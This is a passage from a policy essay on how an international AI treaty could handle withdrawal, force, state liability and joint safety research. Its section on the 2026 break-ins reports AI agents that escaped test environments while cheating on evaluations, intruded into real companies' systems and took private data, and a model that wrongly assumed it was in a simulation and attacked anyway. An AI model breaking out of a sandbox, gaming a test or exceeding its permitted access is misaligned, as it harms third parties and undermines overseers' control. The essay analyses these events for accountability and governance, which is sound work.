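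Banks then do much of the punishing by checking customers from listed countries more closely or turning them away, and governments don't have to organise a sanction. The economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated for the International Monetary Fund in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Pakistan spent more than four years on the list and completed 34 required actions before it came off in 2022. Under an AI treaty, cloud companies, chip suppliers and insurers could punish listed countries in the same way, provided that they lost more by dealing with a listed country than by avoiding it.

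The task force has been less effective against a major power. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on either list that year, although Ukraine asked it to. A year of observation followed by four years on a list would also be far too slow to deal with a training run, though it might work well for a country that has not yet passed an AI law or trained any inspectors.

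North Korea is the most worrying precedent because the inspectors found signs of a breach. In 1992 their samples contradicted the country's declaration about its plutonium. In February 1993 they asked to visit two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans most countries from having nuclear weapons. The Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

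North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and new reactors. The deal broke down in 2002 after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, withdrew from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after that test, more than thirteen years after the inspectors' finding.

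This history gives both schools some support. The 1994 bargain froze plutonium production for about eight years, which the threat of punishment had not achieved. But North Korea looked for another route to a bomb out of the inspectors' sight, and once it had a bomb, sanctions did not make it give the weapon up. Nobody could reverse that gain, and the same might be true if a state obtained a very powerful AI model.

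### How easy should it be to leave?

North Korea could escape an accusation by withdrawing, so a treaty's rules on withdrawal are part of its rules on breach. Governments also need to know when the restrictions will end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) examines how an agreement that caps training compute should loosen or end. It reviews earlier arms control and environmental treaties and finds none that set specific conditions for ending the treaty because it had done its work. They mostly cover only how a dissatisfied party can leave.

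Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for developers to train larger models safely, including protection against rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. The parties would have to accept these conditions. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. A party could also withdraw earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its most important interests.

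Finke bases the four-month notice period on how quickly a data centre can be built. A country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up and start building one. The fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began would be free in time to respond. If every country capable of frontier AI had joined, there would be no such outsider, and Finke would include no right to withdraw.

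A drawback of the five-year term is that a party that wants the limits to end apparently only has to wait and refuse to extend them. Finke notes that developers who expected a fixed limit to expire could spend the time preparing to race. They might stockpile chips and start a huge training run the day the limit expires. But governments know so little about what AI will be like in 2031 that few would sign anything permanent.

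The superintelligence agreement is much stricter. A party must give 12 months' notice before leaving, and during that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, the others may still act against it if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they know of no earlier treaty with exit terms this demanding. They want to prevent one departure from setting off a race.

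A departing government seems unlikely to obey those terms. A state that leaves in order to build advanced AI needs its chips, so it would do better to stop cooperating, or to stay in the agreement and cheat. The naval treaty of 1922 suggests that barring withdrawal can lead a state to cheat secretly instead of leaving openly. The treaty did not allow a party to leave before the end of 1936, and Japan secretly exceeded its limits while still a member. Finke counts the treaty as a relative success and uses it to argue against withdrawal clauses, but the violations that Downs and colleagues describe make it a doubtful model.

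If leaving is easy, a government can threaten to leave whenever the council criticises it, and each departure gives the others a reason to follow. The United States acted lawfully when it left the treaty on missile defence in 2002 and both times it gave notice that it would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, but a lawful exit from an AI treaty could be as dangerous as a breach.

A short notice period would be safer if inspections continued until its last day and no party could leave while under investigation. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons offers a partial precedent, since a state in an armed conflict stays bound by it until the conflict ends. A ban on leaving during an investigation could not physically stop a state from leaving, but it would make leaving to avoid a finding clearly a second breach. That would settle the kind of question that still divides governments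 over North Korea, whose withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty many do not recognise. The other parties could prepare their response before the notice period ended.

### Should a treaty authorise force?

As a last resort, the superintelligence agreement lets its parties sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize chips, or destroy data centres by military action. They must normally try sanctions and the Security Council first. The attacking state must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Parties can also use these measures against countries that never joined.

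Scher and colleagues argue that powerful states would attack a project they thought could destroy them, whatever the treaty said. With written rules, everyone would at least know what to expect, and there would be fewer excuses for a wider war. They also think the threat of attack is essential for deterring governments that see superintelligence as a prize and do not believe it is dangerous.

The main objection is that such a clause could start the war it is supposed to prevent, and the draft describes the measures as escalatory. A government that acted on a false alarm would have bombed an innocent country. If the target had nuclear weapons, it might retaliate before hearing the public explanation. The United States or China would also be unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate after an attack on one of its own data centres. A state that feared an attack would also have good reason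 to put its chips underground, where inspectors would have more trouble finding them.

The legal basis for using force is weak as well. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most governments deny that this covers a threat that is still some way off. Training a model is not an armed attack. The Charter also overrides any conflicting treaty, and countries outside the agreement would not have consented to any of its terms.

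Scher and colleagues cite the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. In two of the cases, inspectors also lost access. They left Iraq just before the bombing and did not return for nearly four years, and Iran suspended cooperation with the nuclear agency within weeks of the 2025 strikes. An attack may delay a project, but it can also leave outsiders knowing less about what remains.

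Threats of force are therefore least believable against the two states most likely to build superintelligence, and most believable against weak states, which are the least likely to build it. Scher and colleagues mention a less violent alternative, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters. This would make a penalty fast and certain without an air strike. But each government would have to trust that its rival would not use the switch in an ordinary crisis, and that no hacker could find it.

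## Who answers for what AI companies and AI agents do?

A treaty's penalties fall on states, but a breach of an AI treaty will usually have been caused by a private company, or by its AI agent without anyone at the company intending it. Lawyers must then decide whether the state is responsible for the act itself, only for its own carelessness in supervising the company, or not at all.

### The break-ins of 2026

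In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, AI agents escaped the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data.

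Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI called the agents' actions dangerous and said that "no human directed" them.

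Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic found the cases on 24 July and sent notices on 27 July. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. In the worst case, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. The test machines had stayed connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported. Anthropic later found a fourth case, and all four occurred in tests built by Irregular, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

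### When is a company's act the state's own?

The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the general rules of state responsibility in 2001. A state answers for its own organs, such as its army and ministries, even when they exceed their orders. It answers for a private company that exercises governmental powers under the state's law, or that acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. It also answers if it later adopts the company's act as its own.

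Courts require a great deal of control before they treat a private group's acts as a state's own. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua. It still held that the rebels' abuses were not American acts, because the United States had not controlled the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, a government is not responsible for a developer's break-in to a foreign network just because it buys the developer's models or licenses its tests. It might be responsible if one of its intelligence agencies directed the developer to try out an agent on that network.

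More rarely, a state becomes responsible for private conduct by adopting it afterwards. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going, and the International Court of Justice held that it had become an act of the state. A government that kept and used data that a company's AI agent had taken by accident might become responsible for the taking in the same way.

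OpenAI and Anthropic describe the tests as their own, so the break-ins were probably not acts of the United States. By contrast, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which counted nineteen unauthorised acts by agents in its tests, is part of the government, so its conduct is the state's conduct even if no official wanted the result. But a state is responsible only if the conduct also breaks an obligation, and the British government has argued that entering computers abroad does not in itself violate a rule of sovereignty.

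### What counts as reasonable care?

A state that did not commit an act may still answer for failing to prevent it. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Nobody proved who had laid them, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The duty therefore depends heavily on what a government knows, which will be little if it never asks its AI developers about their tests.

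A 2011 opinion on deep-seabed mining by an international tribunal is a closer parallel to AI. Private companies can explore the deep seabed only if a state sponsors them. The judges said the sponsor must pass suitable laws and enforce them, and must take more care when the activity is riskier. A sponsor that has met these duties does not have to pay for damage its company causes, even if the company can't pay. The judges recognised that some victims would get nothing, and suggested a trust fund to compensate them.

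States still disagree about whether a general duty of care is binding in cyberspace. In 2015, a group of government experts at the UN included such a duty among voluntary norms for cyberspace.

The disclosures of 2026 probably raised the standard of care. Before July, a government could say it had not foreseen an agent escaping from a test and attacking a third party. That will be harder to say next time, especially since OpenAI has warned that many other models, including ones anyone can download, will soon have comparable abilities.

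### Duties that a treaty could impose at home

A treaty can define what care requires, so that a victim's government does not have to argue about it afterwards. For example, each party could promise to license tests of agents with strong hacking skills, inspect the test sites and fine developers that break the terms. The terms could include two measures that Anthropic said would have helped it find the problem sooner: checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the test logs in real time. A clause this specific would leave governments much less choice than the Council of Europe's convention, which lets them use voluntary measures for private companies.

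The treaty should also make each party name one national authority with the power to enforce these terms and a duty to answer foreign governments. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and researchers know most about frontier AI but governments have the power to act. Xiao recommends starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which the incident channel between the United States and China could connect. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, argues that differing national rules make it harder for governments and companies to apply shared rules on responsibility when harm crosses a border.

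The European Union already has an authority of this kind, the AI Office, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web pointed out that refusing to provide information is itself punishable. But The Next Web also reported that the unit with these powers had only 36 people when the powers took effect.

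The break-ins are the first test of these powers. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office and to the public, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Among other things, it asked whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. Formal investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, but on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

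Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these events at all. The act exempts research, and both companies were testing models. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. The duty to report has a similar gap. Providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. According to *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, the act's definition covers death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A repairable break-in that exposes some private data might not qualify. A treaty could avoid both problems by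 expressly covering tests and defining any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems as an incident.

A treaty would also reduce diplomatic conflict over this kind of enforcement. President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google in July 2026 under a different law. If the United States had agreed to the same duties, it would have less reason to treat a fine on an American developer as an attack on American industry.

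### Amodei's plan as a model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has outlined domestic duties that a treaty could copy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests that American law require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators placed inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for frontier development. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei also suggests giving the government authority to block training or releases.

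These duties contain much of what accountability requires. Developers would have to explain themselves, outsiders could check their explanations, and the government could impose a consequence before any harm occurred. In a treaty, each party would promise to enact these duties and show the others that it was enforcing them. None of Amodei's five principles concerns compensation for victims, so a treaty would have to add that. The United States may also lack the law it would need to comply. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that AI legislation there has largely stalled, but that Democrats will take control of Congress in January and their leaders support a bill.

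David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's largest firms shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but businesses making many small custom models can't. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and all the revenue of one earning $10 million.

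A size threshold would remove much of this problem. An earlier Anthropic framework, from June 2026, would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz. It would cover few start-ups. But such a threshold leaves out small downloadable models, which VandeHei and Allen note have also long worried safety advocates.

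Sacks's charge is harder to dismiss on the question of who writes the rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, questioned whether the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Regulatory capture would do more lasting damage in a treaty than in national law, because no country could repeal the rules alone. But governments with no stake in American developers would examine those rules before accepting them. It would be sensible to put the duty to test and the power to block in the treaty itself, and to leave thresholds and testing methods to a body that can revise them and that gives developers no vote.

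### Cosmos 954

Under strict liability, whoever is liable pays for the damage even if they were careful, so victims can be compensated for accidents that good rules fail to prevent. States accepted strict liability for damage that space objects cause on the ground in the 1972 Space Liability Convention. A state must pay if it launches the object, arranges its launch or provides the territory or facility for it, even when the launch is private. A separate 1967 treaty makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those companies.

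In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a large area. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million from the Soviet Union. It also complained that Moscow had not warned it that the satellite was about to fall. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, without admitting liability.

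This is an encouraging precedent, because a superpower paid a neighbour during the Cold War without a court order. But Canada waited three years and recovered only about a fifth of what it had spent. If the talks had failed, Canada could have asked for a claims commission, but the commission's decision would have been binding only if both sides had agreed to that. The amount was also trivial for a superpower, and a state might be much less willing to pay for an AI accident that cost billions.

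### Making the operator pay

The nuclear liability conventions, the first of which date from 1960 and 1963, place liability on companies instead. The operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable for an accident, and victims can't sue the firms that supplied its parts, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. In return, the treaties let governments cap the operator's liability. Operators must carry insurance or other financial security, and under the 1963 convention the state covers any shortfall up to the cap.

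Compulsory insurance can also encourage care before an accident. Suppose a developer's tests have a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing $500 million of damage. An insurer would have to charge at least $5 million a year to cover this. If better isolation of the test machines reduced the chance to 1 in 500, the premium would fall to about $1 million, so the developer would save money by spending less than $4 million a year on isolation. But insurers have little experience with runaway agents and would have to guess at these probabilities. They also couldn't cover a worldwide catastrophe, because nobody would be able to pay afterwards.

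Channelling would have helped in Anthropic's cases, where a victim might have had to work out whether Anthropic or Irregular was to blame. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A treaty could make the developer solely responsible by naming it as the operator whenever anyone tests its unreleased model. The developer could then recover money from its testing partner under their contract.

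The nuclear conventions help only where governments join them. The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the main ones when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid other countries nothing for the contamination.

### One break-in under three rules

Suppose that Hugging Face had been a Brazilian company, that Brazil and the United States were parties to the same treaty, and that the due diligence clause included the licensing and notice duties described above. The table shows who would owe what to the victim.

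| Rule | Notice | Repair | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law | The United States, if its officials know of a danger; otherwise the developer, if national law or a contract requires it | Nobody under international law, unless the United States broke a duty | The developer, if the victim wins in a national court |
| Due diligence clause | The developer tells the American authority, which tells Brazil | The developer, under its licence, with the United States obliged to enforce this | The developer; the United States only for losses that its own lack of care caused |
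| Strict liability of the state | Nobody, unless the treaty adds a duty | The United States pays for it | The United States, which can recover the money from the developer |

Under general law, the Brazilian company would depend largely on the developer's goodwill. The real Hugging Face was fairly fortunate in this respect. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's help in investigating and repairing the damage. With a less cooperative developer, the victim might have to sue in a foreign court and prove carelessness. The signs that OpenAI missed in May would help prove it, but the victim would first have to learn about them.

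Under a due diligence clause, Brazil would ask what the American authority had done. If the authority had never inspected the tests, the United States would be in breach and would owe compensation for any loss that an inspection would have prevented. If it had inspected them and OpenAI had concealed a problem, the United States' only remaining duty would be enforcement. Under strict liability, Brazil wouldn't have to argue about what the authority had done, and the United States would have a financial reason to supervise developers well even where the treaty didn't say how.

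The treaty should have a separate rule for notice. Anthropic would have met a deadline of three days from discovery, since it found the cases on a Friday and sent notices the following Monday, but by then about three months had passed since the first break-in. So the treaty should also require developers to monitor their tests. Strict liability could discourage disclosure. Two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing, and a developer that would have to pay for any damage it revealed might prefer to stay silent. Here too, developers should lose much more by hiding an incident than by reporting it. The European Commission's practice of not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing is also worth copying.

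### Tracing the cause, and models anyone can run

Liability is easier to assign for satellites and reactors than for AI agents. Investigators can match a large piece of a radioactive satellite to the country that launched it, but an intrusion by an AI agent may look like the work of any hacker. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, but most of the evidence identifying OpenAI's models was in OpenAI's own records. A treaty could require developers to keep such records for several years. If they were missing, a judge could presume that the developer's agent had caused the harm. That presumption should apply only when other evidence points to the developer, because otherwise anyone with a damaged computer could claim compensation from it.

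The Space Liability Convention covers death, injury, and loss of or damage to property. Copying a private database does not damage property in the ordinary sense, so an AI treaty would have to cover stolen data and the cost of restoring systems.

Responsibility is harder to assign for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model as a file that anyone can download, modify and run. Suppose a Chinese company released such a model, someone in Canada removed its safeguards, and an unknown person used the result to attack a hospital in Kenya. No one would hold a licence for the attacking computer, as an operator does for a nuclear reactor, and the attacker might be impossible to find or unable to pay. China could be made to pay because the model came from there, much as a launching state pays for damage caused by its satellite. But the developer lost control of the model when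 it released it, and a state that faced unlimited claims would probably ban such releases.

A ban would also harm safety in some ways. Xiao writes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the Hugging Face incident. It might be fairer to make developers liable if they release a model without running agreed tests, and to compensate other victims from a common fund. Oil importers already finance such a fund for tanker spills, and it can pay even if nobody identifies the ship. A levy on frontier developers or on sales of advanced chips could finance one for AI.

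### Could AI agents obey a treaty?

Another approach, proposed in *Treaty-Following AI*, is to build agents that carry out their users' instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. If the treaty banned attacks on power grids, for example, these agents would refuse an order to attack one. The proposal covers agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later, so it would not have covered the break-ins of 2026. A treaty could extend the proposal to private agents by obliging each party to require treaty-following agents from its companies.

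Building AI agents to follow treaties could prevent some violations instead of punishing them. It might also reduce the need for intrusive monitoring, since inspectors could check how an agent was built without watching everything a government did with it. A government that wanted to exploit a loophole would also need an agent that would help it do so. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states answer for their agents' acts under an updated reading of the rules on state responsibility, and argues that giving agents legal personality is unnecessary and could backfire. A clear treaty clause would be safer than a new reading, since the existing rules deal with people and organisations.

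The technical problem is that an agent must understand its situation to obey a rule. In one Anthropic test, the model Claude Mythos 5 noted that its planned step would be wrong on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and went ahead. Anthropic later edited a record of the test to make it clearer that the systems were real, but the model still took offensive actions. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the agent a state used was the one they had examined, which would require much of the verification that the proposal is meant to reduce.

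Someone must also decide what the treaty means. One option is for AI agents to apply the standard rules in the United Nations' convention on treaties, which start from the ordinary meaning of the words, given their context and the treaty's purpose. Those rules often allow more than one reasonable interpretation. For example, American and Chinese agents might follow their own governments' differing interpretations of the promise to keep humans "involved" in major military decisions.

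The other option in *Treaty-Following AI* is to write special rules of interpretation into the treaty and set up an arbitral or judicial body to settle disputes. Both governments could then update their agents to follow its rulings. Until that body ruled, an agent could stop and ask a human whenever the text was unclear. That would work for a trade ministry, but armed forces would want the power to overrule an agent that hesitated during an attack. A state could use the same power to break the treaty, so the agent should keep a record of every override for the arbitrators to examine.

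## Can joint safety research make an AI race less dangerous?

While penalties and liability raise the cost of unsafe AI development, joint safety research would lower the cost of safe development. This could help even a state that doesn't trust its rivals' promises. The usual argument for joint research is that safety knowledge is a public good, so developers acting alone fund too little of it.

### Why developers underfund safety research

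A public good is something that people can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from those who didn't pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. A published method for keeping AI agents inside a test environment would also be a public good. A Chinese laboratory could use it no matter who had paid to develop it, and doing so would leave no less for an American laboratory.

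Suppose a safety method costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five states $40 million in expected damage. It is worth $200 million in total, but no state would pay for it alone. If all five split the cost, each pays $20 million and comes out $20 million ahead. But each would do better if the other four paid, so the work may never happen without an agreement.

Companies, too, are tempted to spend too little on safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have less reason to pay for preventing harms from AI because many of those harms fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that safety research has high upfront costs and also benefits competitors, and suggests that exploratory work probably suffers most.

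Customers offset some of the pressure on AI developers to underspend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on another company's AI and bear costs when it misbehaves. These businesses will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally raises the developer's spending on safety. But the analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, and a business that would pay for a more reliable chatbot has little reason to pay for a lower chance of a worldwide disaster.

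A single state might also pay for everything. If the United States expected to save $150 million from the $100 million method, it would fund the work whatever others did. The public-good argument therefore shows that governments should fund safety research, but not that they must do it together. Joint research spreads the cost, and each side is more likely to trust results it helped produce. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces a statement in which leading Chinese and Western AI scientists called for international safety and verification funds that would eventually equal a third of AI research and development.

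### A simple model of the race

More safety knowledge does not guarantee a safer race, because competitors choose how much of it to use. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

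A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it dislikes losing. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − D, and its expected payoff from winning is then about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as the second figure is at least as large as the first, which is true when s is no more than D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so:

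leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and D/e

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster. The second team could win only by cutting its safety to 0.05, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.05. Its expected payoff from losing is the same (0.25 × (1 − 0.8)).

Armstrong and colleagues did not vary the cost of safety, so the following extension is not in their paper. Suppose joint research reduces the cost, so that a unit of safety slows a team by k instead of 1. This is a simple version of what Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, call the safety tax. To make up the lead, the second team must now cut its safety to s − D/k, and the same reasoning gives:

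leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and D/(k × e)

| Case | Lead (D) | Cost of safety (k) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joint research | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Research halves the cost of safety | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Sharing also halves the lead | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Contact halves enmity instead | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

If joint research halves how much safety precautions slow a team down, the leader's safety doubles, because the second team gains less speed by skipping them. To make up a lead of 0.2, the second team must now give up 0.4 of safety instead of 0.2. If the shared results also help the second team catch up, the whole benefit disappears. If working together instead makes the teams less hostile, the second team gains less by overtaking, and the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries and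 merging projects could reduce this hostility.

The model leaves out a great deal:

- *Time.* Each team chooses once, so nobody can catch up later, retaliate or wait for better safety methods.
- *Accidents by losers.* Only the winner can cause a disaster.
- *Partial success.* The winner takes the whole prize, and even a tiny lead decides the race.
- *Uncertainty.* In this version, everybody knows the exact size of the lead.
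- *Ambition.* A team can't respond to cheaper safety by building a more powerful and more dangerous system.

The numbers are therefore useful only for showing which way each change pushes, and the last omission could reverse even that.

### When safer technology leads to bolder choices

Drivers who feel protected by a seat belt may drive faster. Researchers call this risk compensation, and it usually reduces the benefit of a safety measure without eliminating it. The preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how competition could make risk compensation much worse.

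In one model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At each step, a state can wait, deploy the best version it can build, or deploy a weaker one. In one example, deploying the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster per attempt. If the best version's risk is above about 20 percent, an equilibrium exists in which both states wait while one is ahead and deploy only the weaker version if they draw level. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both always deploy their best version. Research that cut this risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely, because states that had been running a risk of at most 5 percent would now accept 16 percent. A larger reduction would help, because the states can't become any bolder once they always deploy their best version.

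Stafford and colleagues found that greater enmity never reduces the danger, which agrees with the simpler model. But they found that safety research is more likely to help hostile rivals than friendly ones, because hostile rivals already take the largest risks and can't become much less cautious.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a related model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two others, in which competition can cancel all the benefit of a safety breakthrough. But it calls an overall increase in risk "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because that result depends on restrictive assumptions. A partial loss of the benefit seems more likely, so the doubling of safety in the table is close to a best case.

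The models also differ on whether narrowing the lead is bad. Jensen and colleagues found that when safety greatly reduces performance, subsidies that narrow the gap between competitors encourage both to cut corners. In Stafford and colleagues' model, however, a state that hates to lose and has a fair chance of winning with inferior technology may take more risks while it is behind, then become more careful once it catches up. Sharing results with such a state could reduce the danger even if it narrowed the lead.

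An experiment gives this second view some support. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race game in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 of them. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step. An unsafe move advanced the player by 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward, but raised that player's risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe moves. People were more likely to choose an unsafe move when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen one.

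The researchers had not planned the analysis of race position in advance, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest versions. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a shared disaster would hurt everyone. But the finding about opponents is stronger, and it suggests that visible caution by one side could encourage caution by the other.

### Is it dangerous to know how far ahead a rival is?

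Researchers who work together learn something about each other's abilities, and Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge can increase the danger. In their model, two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 face a 50 percent chance of disaster if neither knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67 percent if both know everything. Teams that know nothing choose a moderate level of safety. Teams that learn they are almost equally capable cut safety to nearly zero, which adds more risk than is removed by the extra care a leader takes on learning that its lead is large.

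Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reached a more hopeful result than Armstrong and colleagues. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that learn they are close take more risk. Overall, the race was safer when states knew each other's capabilities than when each knew only its own, except when a small advantage in performance almost guaranteed victory. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, any advantage guarantees victory, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

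Rivals can no longer be completely ignorant of each other's progress, because companies sell their models and publish test results. Secrecy about unreleased models may do more harm. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that the longer a firm can hide its progress, the harder it is for two firms to sustain a slower pace, because each could build a large lead before the other responded. Joint research that helped states verify each other's progress could therefore make restraint easier, even if the same information made a close race more tense.

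### Would safety research also make AI more powerful?

Some safety methods have also made AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites this as a method that improves both safety and performance. Using shared safety results to build more powerful systems is called capability spillover.

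Spillover that helps every developer equally leaves the lead unchanged, so it does no harm in the race calculation. In reality, it could bring dangerous systems sooner, before other safety work is ready. If spillover mainly helps the second team, it narrows the lead, and a leading state would object for strategic reasons even if the race became no more dangerous.

But some spillover may be worth accepting. In the example above, if research halved the cost of safety and spillover cut the lead by a quarter, the leader's safety would still rise from 0.25 to about 0.38. States can also choose topics with little spillover, such as methods for verifying agreements. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early locks were simple enough to explain without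 revealing sensitive weapons information. Safety will often be harder to separate from capabilities in AI, because some safety measures may need advanced capabilities to work at all, as Blomquist and colleagues point out.

Complete openness might end the race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three competing laboratories and found that they would slow down if all of them published every capability finding immediately. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that are exactly level take no precautions, but they can still pull ahead by cutting safety, whereas Gan's laboratories can't pull ahead at all. Real publications come late and leave things out, so they might bring rivals closer together while leaving each with a reason to rush. That could be worse than either secrecy or full openness.

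### Would governments fund research instead of slowing down?

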